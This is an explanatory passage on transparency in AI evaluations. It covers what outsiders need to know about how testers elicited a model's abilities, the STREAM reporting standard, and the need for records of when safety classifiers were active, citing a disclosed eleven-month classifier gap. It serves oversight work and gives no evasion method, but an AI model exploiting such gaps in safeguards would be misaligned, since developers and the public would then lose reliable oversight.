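Outsiders need to know how the testers elicited the model's abilities, including which version they used, whether it refused requests, what tools it had, how much computation it could use and how many attempts it got. METR staff contributed to a reporting standard called STREAM, which sets out what companies should share to show that their tests were rigorous. According to METR (2025), STREAM focused at the time on chemical and biological weapons, so tests of hacking ability would need a similar standard.

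Checking which safeguards were active at release requires records of when each one was running and which products and internal systems it covered. Developers need these records too, because they can be wrong about their own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. If a critic had claimed during those months that a classifier was missing, Anthropic might have wrongly denied it in good faith.
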